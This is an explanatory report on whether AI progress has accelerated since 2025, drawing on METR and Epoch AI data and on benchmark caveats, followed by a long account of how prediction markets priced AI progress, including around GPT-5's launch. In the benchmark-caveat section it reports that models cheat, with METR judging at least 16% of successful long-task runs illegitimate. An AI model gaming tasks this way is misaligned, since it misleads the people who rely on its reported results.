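METR guesses AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although it thinks other factors probably contributed to the change in late 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though it accepts free use of their models. This makes its judgement more credible than a company's own claim, but readers cannot check it because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

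The speed-up implied by the public evidence depends heavily on where the trend is assumed to bend. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026, it calculated a speed-up of 1.86 times if the break came at Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28 times if it came one model later. Mythos scored so far above the models around it that any short trend line ending there was steep. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models in METR's data continue along the steeper line, which makes that explanation much less plausible.

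A jump and a change of pace could both have happened. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope about 1.6 times the old one also fits well. dprkay suspects the pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached double only recently, but warns that the error bars are so wide that the whole pattern could be noise.

An alternative explanation, proposed by nostalgebraist, is that reinforcement learning sped up progress at OpenAI first and at Anthropic later. The argument rests partly on the size of the change. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the one in 2024, the frontier should now be advancing about four times as fast as it did originally, but each company's pace has doubled only once. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents were not good enough at the time.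 Anthropic had also been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either change, which would explain how it caught up and took the lead.

Epoch AI's public scores, which allow a rough test of this account, support the part about Anthropic. The company's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by about 24 points a year up to Claude Fable 5.2. The second rate is 1.9 times the first, the same ratio METR estimated from internal data.

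The account fits OpenAI less well, because OpenAI seems to have sped up a second time. Its best score rose by about 13 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, then by about 21 points a year until GPT-6.2 Astra, which is about 1.7 times as fast. The ratio falls to about 1.4 if the later period starts two months later, at GPT-5.2 Pro. These estimates use only the end points and depend on the records of autumn 2026, since Epoch AI still described the frontier as a straight line in its summer data. But the speed-up is consistent with METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers, and a late start on reinforcement learning at Anthropic would not explain it.

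Explanations other than AI assistance remain possible. OpenAI's pre-training loss also fell steeply in 2026, quite possibly because the company was catching up on postponed work. METR rules out faster growth in training compute as the explanation at Anthropic, but not better use of the same compute. METR's team saw internal data on reinforcement learning that might settle nostalgebraist's question, but the data are not public. dprkay notes that one Anthropic researcher quoted in the report favoured an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted that explanation.

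The claim about AI assistance is also more demanding than "doubling" suggests. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose growth in training compute and better methods each contributed half of past progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double, because 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1. Cotra allows a range of two to three times for this speedup.

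Better methods require both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of each, so AI would have to multiply the researchers' work by four to nine. Cotra raises this to about ten, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and the required factor would be much smaller if reinforcement learning or hiring produced part of the acceleration.

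Progress has therefore probably sped up a second time since late 2025, but the cause is unsettled. Participants in the dispute disagree about whether this second speed-up happened, and none of them argues that progress has slowed.

### Whether the measures flatter progress

The three measures on which Epoch AI's study found faster progress mostly test programming and mathematics. A computer can check the answers in both, which makes them ideal for reinforcement learning, and the laboratories have concentrated on them. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated in work that is harder to check. METR's finding about Anthropic has the same limitation, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, doubts that the finding extends to more complex real-world work.

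Results from WeirdML V2 suggest that this matters even within programming. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which is not what developers have been training models for. A single straight line fitted the results best, which indicates steady improvement rather than a slowdown. However, the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a moderate change in slope. No comparable series exists for tasks that no program can score, so there is little evidence of either an acceleration or a slowdown on those tasks.

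Training on the skills being tested is another reason for doubt. *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR's set had only 14 tasks in the most relevant range of lengths, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably. Most of the tasks were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises, which test skills that OpenAI has openly targeted in its coding models. The essay does not accuse the laboratories of training for METR's chart, but they have commercial reasons to improve these skills, and doing so would have the same effect on the chart.

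When METR revised its set of tasks, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Their horizons should have fallen if the models had done well mainly because they were tuned to the old tasks, so the increases count against that explanation. The increases don't show that the models are equally good at other kinds of work, because the new tasks resemble the old ones and many tasks appear in both sets.

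Models also cheat. METR reviewed runs that had counted as successes on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. If the same share applied to tasks of every length, a 12-hour horizon would fall to about 7 hours. That is a large correction, but it equals only two or three months of progress at the recent pace. Cheating could hide a slowdown only if it kept becoming more common.

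A deeper problem is that the units of both scales are partly a choice. Claude Opus 4.6 had twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Measured in hours, that increase was as large as all previous progress combined. On a logarithmic scale it was one doubling among many, and on the ECI it was a gain of 1.7 points, within the margin of error. ECI points are equal in size only if scores follow the assumed curve, and a different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others.

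This also casts some doubt on the acceleration of 2024. The ECI and the time horizon both combine older, easier tests with newer ones that require many steps of reasoning. If the newer tests separate models more sharply than the statistics allow for, steady improvement would appear to speed up as models moved from the old tests to the new. Both measures would then show an acceleration at about the same time for the same reason, so their agreement would be weaker confirmation than it seems. WeirdML V2, which is a single test throughout, shows no acceleration, which is consistent with this explanation.

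The ranking of models is much less sensitive to these choices. Any scale on which a higher score means a better model will show new records, and there would be no new records if progress had stopped. The mathematical results that OpenAI reported from its models in 2026 also do not depend on a scale. The measures are therefore good evidence that progress has not stopped, reasonably good evidence that it did not slow after 2024, and weaker evidence for any particular rate of acceleration.

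The remaining objection is that scores have risen faster than usefulness. Benchmark tasks are self-contained and have a clear goal. Lee contrasts them with ordinary jobs, in which a task depends on other people, the goal changes along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether someone did it well. Reliability matters too, since few employers would accept work that fails half the time. METR's horizon for the best public models was an eighth as long at 80% reliability as at 50%.

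METR found that the 80% horizon has grown at nearly the same rate as the 50% horizon, so models are becoming more reliable at tasks of a given length. But METR calculates both horizons from the same two-parameter curve, so the 80% figure is not a fully independent check. That figure is also based on the same tidy tasks, so it doesn't measure how well models would do in an office. To find out whether useful work has improved more slowly than benchmark scores, researchers would need to give the same real jobs to successive generations of models and have experienced staff grade the results.

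## How prediction markets and forecasting platforms put numbers on AI progress

Benchmarks measure only existing models. Judging whether progress is about to slow also requires estimates of what future models will do, which prediction markets and forecasting platforms provide as probabilities. How informative a probability is depends on the exact question, and traders have put most of their money into AI questions that have little to do with whether progress is hitting limits.

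### One contract from start to finish

In a popular type of market, people bet on which company will have the best AI model at the end of a given month. The August 2025 version on Polymarket, where people trade with cryptocurrency, drew $7.5 million in trading. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?* reprints the market's resolution rule, which defined "best" as the highest score on Chatbot Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern Time on 31 August. The site, now called Arena, shows users answers from two models, lets them vote for the one they prefer, and turns the votes into scores.

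Suppose the contract for Google costs 57 cents and a trader thinks Google has a 65% chance of winning. The trader buys 100 "Yes" contracts for $57. Someone who disagrees buys 100 "No" contracts for $43, and together they put up the $100 that the winner will collect. If Google leads at the deadline, the first trader makes $43, and otherwise loses $57. At a 65% chance, the expected profit is 0.65 × $43 − 0.35 × $57, or $8. At a 57% chance it would be zero, which is why people read the price as a probability of about 57%. Traders who disagree with that probability push the price toward their own estimates by buying "Yes" or "No" contracts.

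The trader can also sell before the deadline. If Google releases a strong model and the price rises to 75 cents, selling the contracts brings in $75, a profit of $18 before any fees. Kalshi, a competing exchange, gave its standard fee in a 2022 filing as 0.07 × C × P × (1 − P), where C is the number of contracts and P is the price in dollars. For 100 contracts at 57 cents, that is $1.72, so the event would need a probability of at least 58.7% for the trader to break even on average. Buyers also usually pay slightly more than sellers receive, so a small difference between the price and a trader's own estimate may not be worth trading on.

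After the deadline, someone proposes the outcome and puts down a deposit, typically $750. According to Polymarket's documentation, other people then have two hours to dispute the outcome. If they dispute both the first proposal and a second one, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on the outcome, and the process takes four to six days in total. Each winning contract pays $1 and each losing one pays nothing.

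A prediction market's written rule decides its outcome, whatever the market's title suggests. *It's Not on the House*, an article on ambiguous contracts by the law firm Steptoe, describes markets on who would perform at the 2026 Super Bowl. The rapper Cardi B danced on stage but did not audibly sing. Polymarket counted this as a performance, while Kalshi read its own rule more narrowly.

### What each venue rewards

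| Venue | What people risk | Who decides the outcome | Reward for being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | Cryptocurrency | Proposers, or token holders after disputes | Profit |
| Kalshi | US dollars | The exchange | Profit |
| Manifold | Play money | Usually the question's author | Play money and standing |
| Metaculus | No money | The platform | A better score |
| Expert panels | Usually no money | The organisers | Reputation, sometimes payment |

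Traders in real-money markets can make money by finding prices that are wrong. Someone who agrees with the price has no reason to trade, and traders with larger budgets can influence it more.

Metaculus instead asks each user for a probability and scores it against the outcome. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who gave probability p to an event receives ln p if it happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not. If forecasters believe the chance is 60%, reporting 60% gives them an expected score of −0.67, while exaggerating to 90% lowers it to −0.98. Forecasters therefore get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a community prediction, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports has been well calibrated across resolved questions. Calibration means that events given a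 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

Anyone can write a question on Manifold, so the site covers topics that the exchanges ignore, but its rules are less reliable. One user planned to settle a question by comparing prices in another market before and after GPT-5's release. The user kept the exact settlement time secret to discourage last-minute manipulation, but warned that someone could still distort the result by spending 1,000 units of play money.

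An expert panel's forecasts depend on whom the organisers select. Good Judgment, for example, uses "Superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier forecasting competitions. Organisers can ask panels about subjects that attract no traders and can collect the reasons behind a forecast. However, members may have little incentive to revise their answers with each piece of news.

### What a price move reveals about limits

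Prices on questions about which company will rank first can swing widely without any change in the expected pace of progress, because these questions compare companies with each other. Suppose companies A and B will each release a model before the deadline, and traders think it equally likely that A's model will score 170 on the ECI and B's 165, or the reverse. If a leak then convinces traders that A has a 90% chance of winning, A's price rises sharply, but the higher of the two scores they expect is still 170.

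| Situation | Price of A | Price of B | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the leak | 50 cents | 50 cents | 170 |
| After the leak | 90 cents | 10 cents | 170 |
| No leak, but both models 10 points weaker | 50 cents | 50 cents | 160 |

A's price nearly doubles after the leak, although traders expect the same frontier as before. In the last row, both companies fall well short of expectations and neither price moves.

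Real prices have behaved similarly. In December 2025, according to The Deep View's *Prediction markets*, Polymarket traders gave Google a 74% chance of having the best model at the end of March 2026 and a 65% chance for the end of June. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic won every month from February to September, including both of these, and that Google won again in October. The ECI record kept rising during this time, so a trader who was right about continued progress could still have lost money on every one of these contracts.

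The lead can also be tiny. On 24 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first on Arena with a score of 1,539, ahead of another Google model at 1,528. On Arena's scale, the probability that users prefer a model with a d-point lead is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), or 51.6% for an 11-point lead. The contract pays the winner in full however small the lead is.

Contracts on release dates are better evidence of company decisions than of model ability. On Polymarket, traders bet on whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 by 15 August 2025. Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket, recorded 1,104 traders and about $1 million of trading. The model had to be available to the public, though an open waiting list was enough. It also had to be called GPT-5 or be widely recognised as the successor to GPT-4. The rules excluded anything labelled GPT-4.5, so Orion did not count because OpenAI had given it that name.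 A falling price could equally reflect poor training results, a shortage of chips, longer safety tests or a change in marketing plans, and even a release on time would not show that the model was much better.

Threshold questions are the most useful for judging limits because they ask whether any model, or a particular one, will reach a stated score. If traders expected slower progress across the industry, the price of a contract on reaching a high score by a fixed date should fall. Prices at several thresholds also show how uncertain traders are. If the contract for at least 1,530 points costs 60 cents and the one for at least 1,540 costs 35 cents, traders are giving a 25% chance to a score in between. Polymarket has listed sets of contracts like this for the first Arena score of an upcoming Claude model.

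Some contracts combine a threshold with a race, such as Kalshi's on which company's model will be first to reach 1,550 on Arena before 2027. Solflare's *Which AI will be the first to hit 1550 on Text Arena?* lists Claude at 38%, ChatGPT at 11% and Gemini at 8%. These prices add up to 57%, a rough estimate of the chance that any of the three reaches 1,550 in time. The sum is more relevant to whether progress is hitting limits than the individual prices, which could all change without affecting the total.

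Other combinations are harder to interpret. The Struct's *Google Gemini Parlay* page describes a contract that paid only if Google led Arena on 31 January 2026 and Gemini 3 scored at least 40% on both Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, two very hard tests. Its price could fall because traders doubted Gemini's abilities or because they had confidence in a rival. Even a simple Arena threshold could understate progress, since users might stop noticing improvements on everyday questions while models keep getting better at difficult work.

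Questions about broad milestones come closest to what many people want to know, but they are the hardest to define. Kalshi's contract pays if a company officially announces that it has achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). In June 2026, Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* showed prices of 64% for an announcement before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031. Calling a system "AGI-level" would not trigger payment. These prices depend on whether a company will want to use the term as well as on what its models can do. A popular Manifold market is instead on whether AI will pass a strict version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person in conversation, by the end of 2029. People use both prices as forecasts of AGI, although they measure different things.

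### Leaderboard rules

The outcome of a market tied to one leaderboard depends on how that leaderboard calculates its scores. Arena can adjust its scores for style by estimating how much answer length and formatting, such as lists and headings, affect votes, then removing that effect. Polymarket's main "best AI model" market uses unadjusted scores, so a model can win partly because users like how its answers look. Polymarket also ran a June 2026 market that used adjusted scores, so different companies could have had the "best" model in the two markets on the same day.

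Tie-breaks can matter when models are close. In August 2025, a tie on score would have gone to the company whose name came first in the alphabet, so Google would have beaten xAI. By June 2026, according to Struct's *Which company has best AI model end of June?*, Polymarket ordered models by Arena rank and broke ties by unrounded score. Several models can share a rank when there are too few votes to separate them. Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* terms also use rank and then score, followed by the number of votes and the earlier release date.

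Kalshi and Polymarket have used opposite rules for ties in markets on whether a company will have a top-ranked model at any time before a deadline. Kalshi's *TOPAI* terms pay nothing for a tie, but Accrue's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model this year?* shows that a tie was enough on Polymarket in 2025.

Kalshi's monthly contracts name individual models, while Polymarket's name companies. In October 2026, Google won on Polymarket, but all three models listed on Kalshi lost, as did every model on Kalshi's list in July and September. If a better model that is not on the list arrives, every listed contract can lose its value, so falling prices on Kalshi may even be a sign of faster progress.

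### Thin trading and locked-up money

Trading volume varies widely between similar questions. By 20 May 2026, Polymarket's market on which company would have the best AI model at the end of June had 7,380 traders and $5 million in volume. The same question for the end of the year had 89 traders and $10,000 by mid-June, according to Struct's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026*. According to Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?*, a market on how high any model's Arena score would rise by the end of 2026 drew about $95,000. Traders therefore put far more money into the June question about which company would lead than into the question about how high scores would rise.

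In a market with few traders, one person can move the price a long way, and an outdated price can remain for days. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that people with a financial interest in AI companies could try to move prices to influence public expectations, and that thinly traded long-term markets are especially vulnerable. Other traders can profit by correcting a manipulated price, but enough of them have to be paying attention, and most are betting on other subjects. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026) reports that sports account for about 90% of the trading on Kalshi.

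Long deadlines create another problem, because traders have to leave their money in the market. If a trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere, a contract certain to pay $1 in three years is worth about 89 cents today. Someone who is sure an event will not happen would therefore pay at most 89 cents for "No", and the "Yes" price could stay at 11 cents even if every trader is sure the event will not happen. The delay also makes likely events look less likely than traders think they are.

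Paying interest on open positions can remove much of this distortion. Kalshi pays eligible US customers 3.5% a year on both open positions and cash. Polymarket has offered 4%, but only on certain markets about elections, political leaders and a ceasefire, not AI.

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, found a similar pattern in 353 million trades on the two exchanges. Le fitted the formula log odds of the event = a + b × log odds implied by the price. If a is zero, b = 1 means prices match the frequencies of events, and a higher b means prices are too close to 50%. On Kalshi, average b rose from 0.99 in the last hour of trading to 1.32 more than a month before closing. At 1.32, a 10-cent price implies a probability of about 5%, and a 70-cent price about 75%. But b varied widely by subject, and Le did not score AI as a separate category, so these corrections may not apply to AI contracts.

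### Inside information

Employees of AI companies often know release dates and test results before the public does. On 27 May 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges of commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering against a Google software engineer (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). Prosecutors allege that the engineer used confidential company data to risk about $2.75 million on Polymarket between October and December 2025, and made about $1.2 million. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these markets in the United States, filed a civil complaint the same day. The law firm Debevoise calls this the first such case against an employee of a public company (*DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge*, 2026).

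*Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that the bets in the case were on Google's annual lists of popular searches. The charges therefore don't show that anyone manipulated an AI market. But there have been suspicious trades on AI releases too. Dubach, in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets*, writes that the same account had earlier made more than $150,000 by predicting when Google would launch Gemini 3.0. The Information found four accounts that together made over $13,000 betting that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 two days before the deadline.

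OpenAI has also fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that a data company flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, including bets on GPT-5's release date. These positions don't prove insider trading, since some people who bet on a release will be right by luck.

Insiders usually push a price closer to the truth, because they profit only if they are right. But other traders lose money to them and may stop trading, which leaves fewer people to correct prices when no insider is involved. A sudden rise in the price of a release-date contract may reflect a leak about the company's schedule, but it is much weaker evidence about how good the model will be.

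### How accurate the prices have been

Polymarket has reported that its prices pointed to the right outcome 90.4% of the time one month before resolution. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) shows that this figure is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who always predicted No would have been right on 74% of the platform's resolved Yes/No markets.

Fan and colleagues instead examined events that did happen. One day before the first public report, prices were at least 50 cents for only 56% of unscheduled geopolitical events, such as military strikes and ceasefires. For scheduled central-bank decisions, prices favoured the correct outcome in all 51 cases.

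They then compared contracts on the same event with different deadlines to separate whether traders expected an event from when they expected it. One week before the United States struck Iran on 28 February 2026, a contract for a strike by that date cost 20 cents, while one for a strike by the end of the year cost 75 cents. Across 282 such sets of contracts, only about one-eighth of the information in prices concerned timing. A model release falls between a surprise attack and a scheduled meeting, because the company plans the date but may keep it secret. If traders treat releases similarly, their prices are better evidence that a model is coming than of the month it will arrive.

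Prediction markets have beaten other forecasters in some comparisons. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that every market-based forecast of the 2024 US presidential race was more accurate than every poll-based model. Lightly traded markets on individual House districts were less accurate. One national election is also a small test, because the same polling errors affect many contracts at once. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* found that Superforecasters beat Polymarket on central-bank decisions, but Good Judgment runs the Superforecaster panel and so has an interest in that result.

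There is much less evidence on AI contracts. Google was priced at 74% and 65% in two contracts in December 2025, and it lost both. If those prices were right and the outcomes were independent, Google would lose both about 9% of the time. But a rival that took the lead by March had a good chance of keeping it until June, so the outcomes were not independent, and the chance of losing both could have been as high as 26%. So these two misses do not show that traders were badly calibrated.

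An accurate price shortly before a deadline doesn't show much skill either. On 24 March 2026, traders gave Claude a 97% chance of being the best model that month, according to PredictMarketCap's *The AI Race According to Prediction Markets* (2026). Anthropic did win, but by 24 March anyone could see who was leading on Arena. For December, traders gave Claude only a 48% chance. A useful test of foresight would compare prices set months ahead with what models later achieved, and would cover whether models reach set thresholds as well as which company leads.

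## How the markets moved when GPT-5 came out

People bet large sums on GPT-5's release date and on whether it would put OpenAI at the top of a leaderboard. The questions most relevant to whether AI was reaching a limit, such as how long a task the model could complete, were on Manifold, where traders use play money.

### Before the launch

In early August 2025, much of the betting was on when GPT-5 would be released. Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week* reports that Polymarket traders put the chance of a release by Sunday 10 August at 75%. The odds had risen for every deadline after Sam Altman appeared on the comedian Theo Von's podcast and posted about the model on X, and after details leaked to the press. Some people suspected insiders of making large purchases from new accounts. Struct's *Will GPT-5 be released by August 10?* lists 1,481 traders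 and $3 million of trading, and its *Will GPT-5 be released by August 5?* lists 880 traders and $872,000.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on Thursday 7 August. The contract for 5 August therefore paid "No", and those for 10 and 15 August paid "Yes". Anyone who had bought "Yes" for 10 August at 75 cents made a 33% profit. On Metaculus, about 1,200 people had answered *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?*, which opened in March 2023. Their community forecast was 14 August, a week after the release.

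Expectations for the model were mixed. Digital Money Box told readers to expect faster replies and better code, but no leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. OpenAI's publicity suggested a bigger advance. Altman promoted the launch with a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon in Star Wars, and promised "PhD-level intelligence for everyone". According to *GPT-5 is out*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he also called the model "a significant step along the path to AGI". OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), described a major leap over all the company's earlier models. The name also raised hopes, because GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each been far better than the model before.

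A trader could expect only a modest improvement and still bet on OpenAI to lead at the end of August.

### What people saw on 7 August

GPT-5 was a group of models under one name. A fast model answered most questions, a slower reasoning model took the harder ones, and a program called a router chose between them. Until then, ChatGPT users had picked a model from a menu. OpenAI removed the menu and retired the older models at the same time.

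GPT-5's first test results were good but not dominant. According to *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), an article in the news outlet Puck, the model scored 74.9% on SWE-bench, a test of real software problems, which was higher than earlier models. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, xAI's Grok 4 kept a significant lead. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2025) wrote that week that GPT-5 put OpenAI back at the top of the benchmarks but was not a step change.

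The presentation went badly. Zvi Mowshowitz collected examples of errors in *GPT-5s Are Alive* (2025), a series of blog posts about the launch. Several charts were wrong, a demonstration game let the player keep jumping in mid-air, and the model gave a popular but false explanation of how wings produce lift.

The router also failed. Altman wrote the next day that it had been out of action for "a chunk of the day", which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Some people who thought they were trying OpenAI's best model therefore got answers from a much weaker one. This could happen even when the router worked. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, complained that a request to "GPT-5" sometimes reached the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, 9 August 2025). Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked GPT-5 first at its high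 reasoning setting but below GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, at its minimal setting.

People's verdicts also depended on what they had used before. Mowshowitz thought GPT-5's reasoning version was a substantial upgrade over o3, mainly because it made fewer false statements, but he thought the fast version was not much better than GPT-4o. The share of subscribers to the $20 plan who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from 7% before the launch to 24% after it, and the share of free users rose from under 1% to 7%. For many of these users, GPT-5 was a much larger change than for people who already relied on o3.

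Many of the angriest complaints had little to do with GPT-5's ability. By the time Fortune published *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash* (2025) on 12 August, thousands of Reddit users had objected to the change. They missed GPT-4o's warmer tone and longer replies, and OpenAI soon restored the model for paying customers. Subscribers also disliked a limit of 200 reasoning messages a week, which OpenAI later raised to 3,000.

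Experienced users were divided. In his survey of outside reactions, Mowshowitz reports that the economist Tyler Cowen found GPT-5 excellent for the questions he cared about. Users of Cursor, a coding tool that made GPT-5 its default model, generally found the results as good as before or better, but many objected to the model's speed. Mowshowitz's followers split about evenly, and he concluded that GPT-5 was "a good (but not great) set of models".

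### Why OpenAI lost the August market

Fortune's *GPT-5 is finally here* (2025), published on launch day, predicted that it would take days or weeks of testing to show whether OpenAI was back on top. Traders did not wait that long. Raab (2025) describes in the newspaper Mint how Foster McCoy, a day trader, made $10,000 in a few hours in early August by betting against GPT-5. McCoy had noticed that people were misreading a ranking site that seemed to favour the new model.

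Polymarket's rule for the end of August used Arena's scores without style control, which adjusts for the length and formatting of answers. A reader pointed out in a comment on Mowshowitz's blog that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led GPT-5 on those unadjusted scores. A trader who looked only at the adjusted scores could have bought the wrong contract.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Gemini has an unadjusted score of 1,470, including 25 points for the look of its answers, and GPT-5 has 1,460, including 5 such points. Adjustment removes those points and puts GPT-5 ahead, 1,455 to 1,445. Both rankings are correct, but only the unadjusted one would decide the contract.

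The price of OpenAI's contract varied widely. Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?* lists the average prices at which some of its traders bought. One trader paid an average of 26.8 cents for "No". At least one of those purchases must have been at or below the average, so "Yes" cost about 73 cents or more at some point. Another trader paid an average of 97.8 cents for "No", so "Yes" must have cost about 2 cents or less at some point. The averages are undated, so they don't show when the price moved.

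On 31 August Google's contract paid $1 and OpenAI's paid nothing. A "No" contract bought at 26.8 cents returned nearly four times its cost. A trader who still held about 1,340 "Yes" contracts, bought at an average of 52 cents, lost almost $700. Trading in xAI's contract totaled about $1.7 million, more than the $1.3 million in Google's.

The result offers a little evidence about GPT-5's quality, since it did not win enough votes to pass a model Google had already released. But some of the fall in OpenAI's price may have come from traders reading the rule properly for the first time.

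The faulty router probably affected the price less than it affected the reviews. Arena's users vote on answers from particular models, so a fault in ChatGPT would not directly lower GPT-5's score. The fault could still have affected the price for a while by making traders pessimistic.

### The year-end market

Kalshi had a market on which company would have the top text model at the end of 2025. Its prices changed much less.

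| Company | Earlier price | Price on 18 August | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemini) | 48.1% | 57% | +8.9 | +19% |
| OpenAI | 25.4% | 20% | −5.4 | −21% |
| xAI | 18.8% | 15% | −3.8 | −20% |
| All three together | 92.3% | 92% | −0.3 | about 0% |

OpenAI's price fell by about a fifth, so traders still thought it had a reasonable chance of retaking the lead with a later model. Google gained almost all of what OpenAI and xAI lost.

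Disappointment with GPT-5 probably doesn't explain the whole change, because xAI's price also fell. If traders had only lowered their opinion of OpenAI, its rivals should all have gained. Splitting OpenAI's lost 5.4 points among them in proportion to their earlier prices would have raised xAI to about 20% and Google to about 52%. Traders must also have become more confident in Google relative to xAI, perhaps because Gemini had stayed ahead of a major new competitor.

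Google's price then barely moved, and PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football* reports it at 58% somewhat later. A Kalshi spokesperson told PYMNTS that its markets were "extremely efficient" and a "source of truth" on AI progress. But McCoy's quick profit suggests that AI markets could be wrong for at least a few hours, even about a published leaderboard. Kalshi's trading volume on AI had grown tenfold since the start of the year, and Raab put trading across AI prediction markets at around $20 million for August.

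The year-end contracts settled at the end of December, after Google had released Gemini 3 and OpenAI had released GPT-5.2. The outcome therefore depended on newer models and does not show whether the markets reacted correctly in August.

### Questions about ability and AGI

The most relevant forecasts were about METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. According to a comment in a Hacker News discussion titled *GPT-5: Key characteristics, pricing and system card*, the median forecast on Manifold and the forum LessWrong was about 2 hours and 45 minutes. METR's result for GPT-5 was about 2 hours and 15 minutes. Traders on Manifold had given a result that low about a 35% chance.

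GPT-5 therefore did somewhat worse than expected, but an outcome with a 35% chance is not very surprising. Its horizon was about 18% below the median forecast, or 0.29 of a doubling. If the horizon doubled every four months, as it did between o1 and GPT-5, the model was a little over a month behind the forecast. At METR's average rate since 2019, one doubling every seven months, it was about two months behind. METR later raised its estimate for GPT-5, but these forecasts were for the original set of tasks.

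A shortfall of this size is weak evidence about whether AI progress is hitting limits, but it is evidence against GPT-5 being a sudden jump, such as to a time horizon of six hours or more.

The Manifold market *Will GPT-5 make Manifold think very near-term AGI is more likely?* would resolve "Yes" if the probability in the site's Turing-test market for 2029 was higher about a month after GPT-5's release than at midnight before it.

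Manifold traders priced "Yes" at 9% in October 2025, after the month had passed, and at 11% in May 2026, when the question was still open. Both prices suggest that traders thought GPT-5 had not raised the odds of AGI by 2029. They don't show that those odds had collapsed, because the rule counts even a rise of a tenth of a point as "Yes", but treats no change, a small fall and a very large fall all as "No". Only about 45 people had traded, and the creator had still not settled the question, so the price may also reflect neglect or uncertainty about how the question would resolve.

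Another Manifold question was whether models released in 2025 would lead Daniel Kokotajlo, a prominent AI forecaster, to expect AGI later (*2025 SOTA LLM releases cause Kokotajlo to increase AGI timeline estimate?*). Its creator decided to wait until the end of 2025 before judging the result, because GPT-5 might disappoint and Gemini 3.0 might then exceed expectations. A fall in Kokotajlo's confidence for some other reason, such as a war over Taiwan, would not count. This made the question more specific, but it would still measure one person's opinion.

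### "Scaling has failed"

Within days, many journalists and commentators treated the launch as evidence that progress had stalled. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely, collects the main examples. New Scientist wrote that GPT-5's modest gains suggested a slowdown, the New Yorker asked what would happen if AI didn't get much better, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall. Two days after the launch, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" and that AGI was overhyped.

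Gary Marcus made the strongest version of the argument. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* that Marcus, in the Financial Times article, called GPT-5 a "central icon" of the attempt to reach AGI by scaling and said it had not worked. GPT-5 had probably taken less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, though its name and publicity made Marcus's reading a natural one. Mowshowitz objects that people were judging the model as though OpenAI had scaled up its compute.

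New Scientist's Alex Wilkins relied more on test scores. He told Obsolete that GPT-5 had added only a few points to GPT-4's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. On HumanEval, a coding test, GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored 0%, 67% and 93.4%. Lovely replied that scores so close to the maximum leave little room for another large jump. The HumanEval gain also looks larger when measured by errors, since GPT-4 failed five times as many problems as GPT-5 (33% against about 7%). According to Lovely, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 scored 2.8% and GPT-5 scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified, a harder coding test with more room for improvement.

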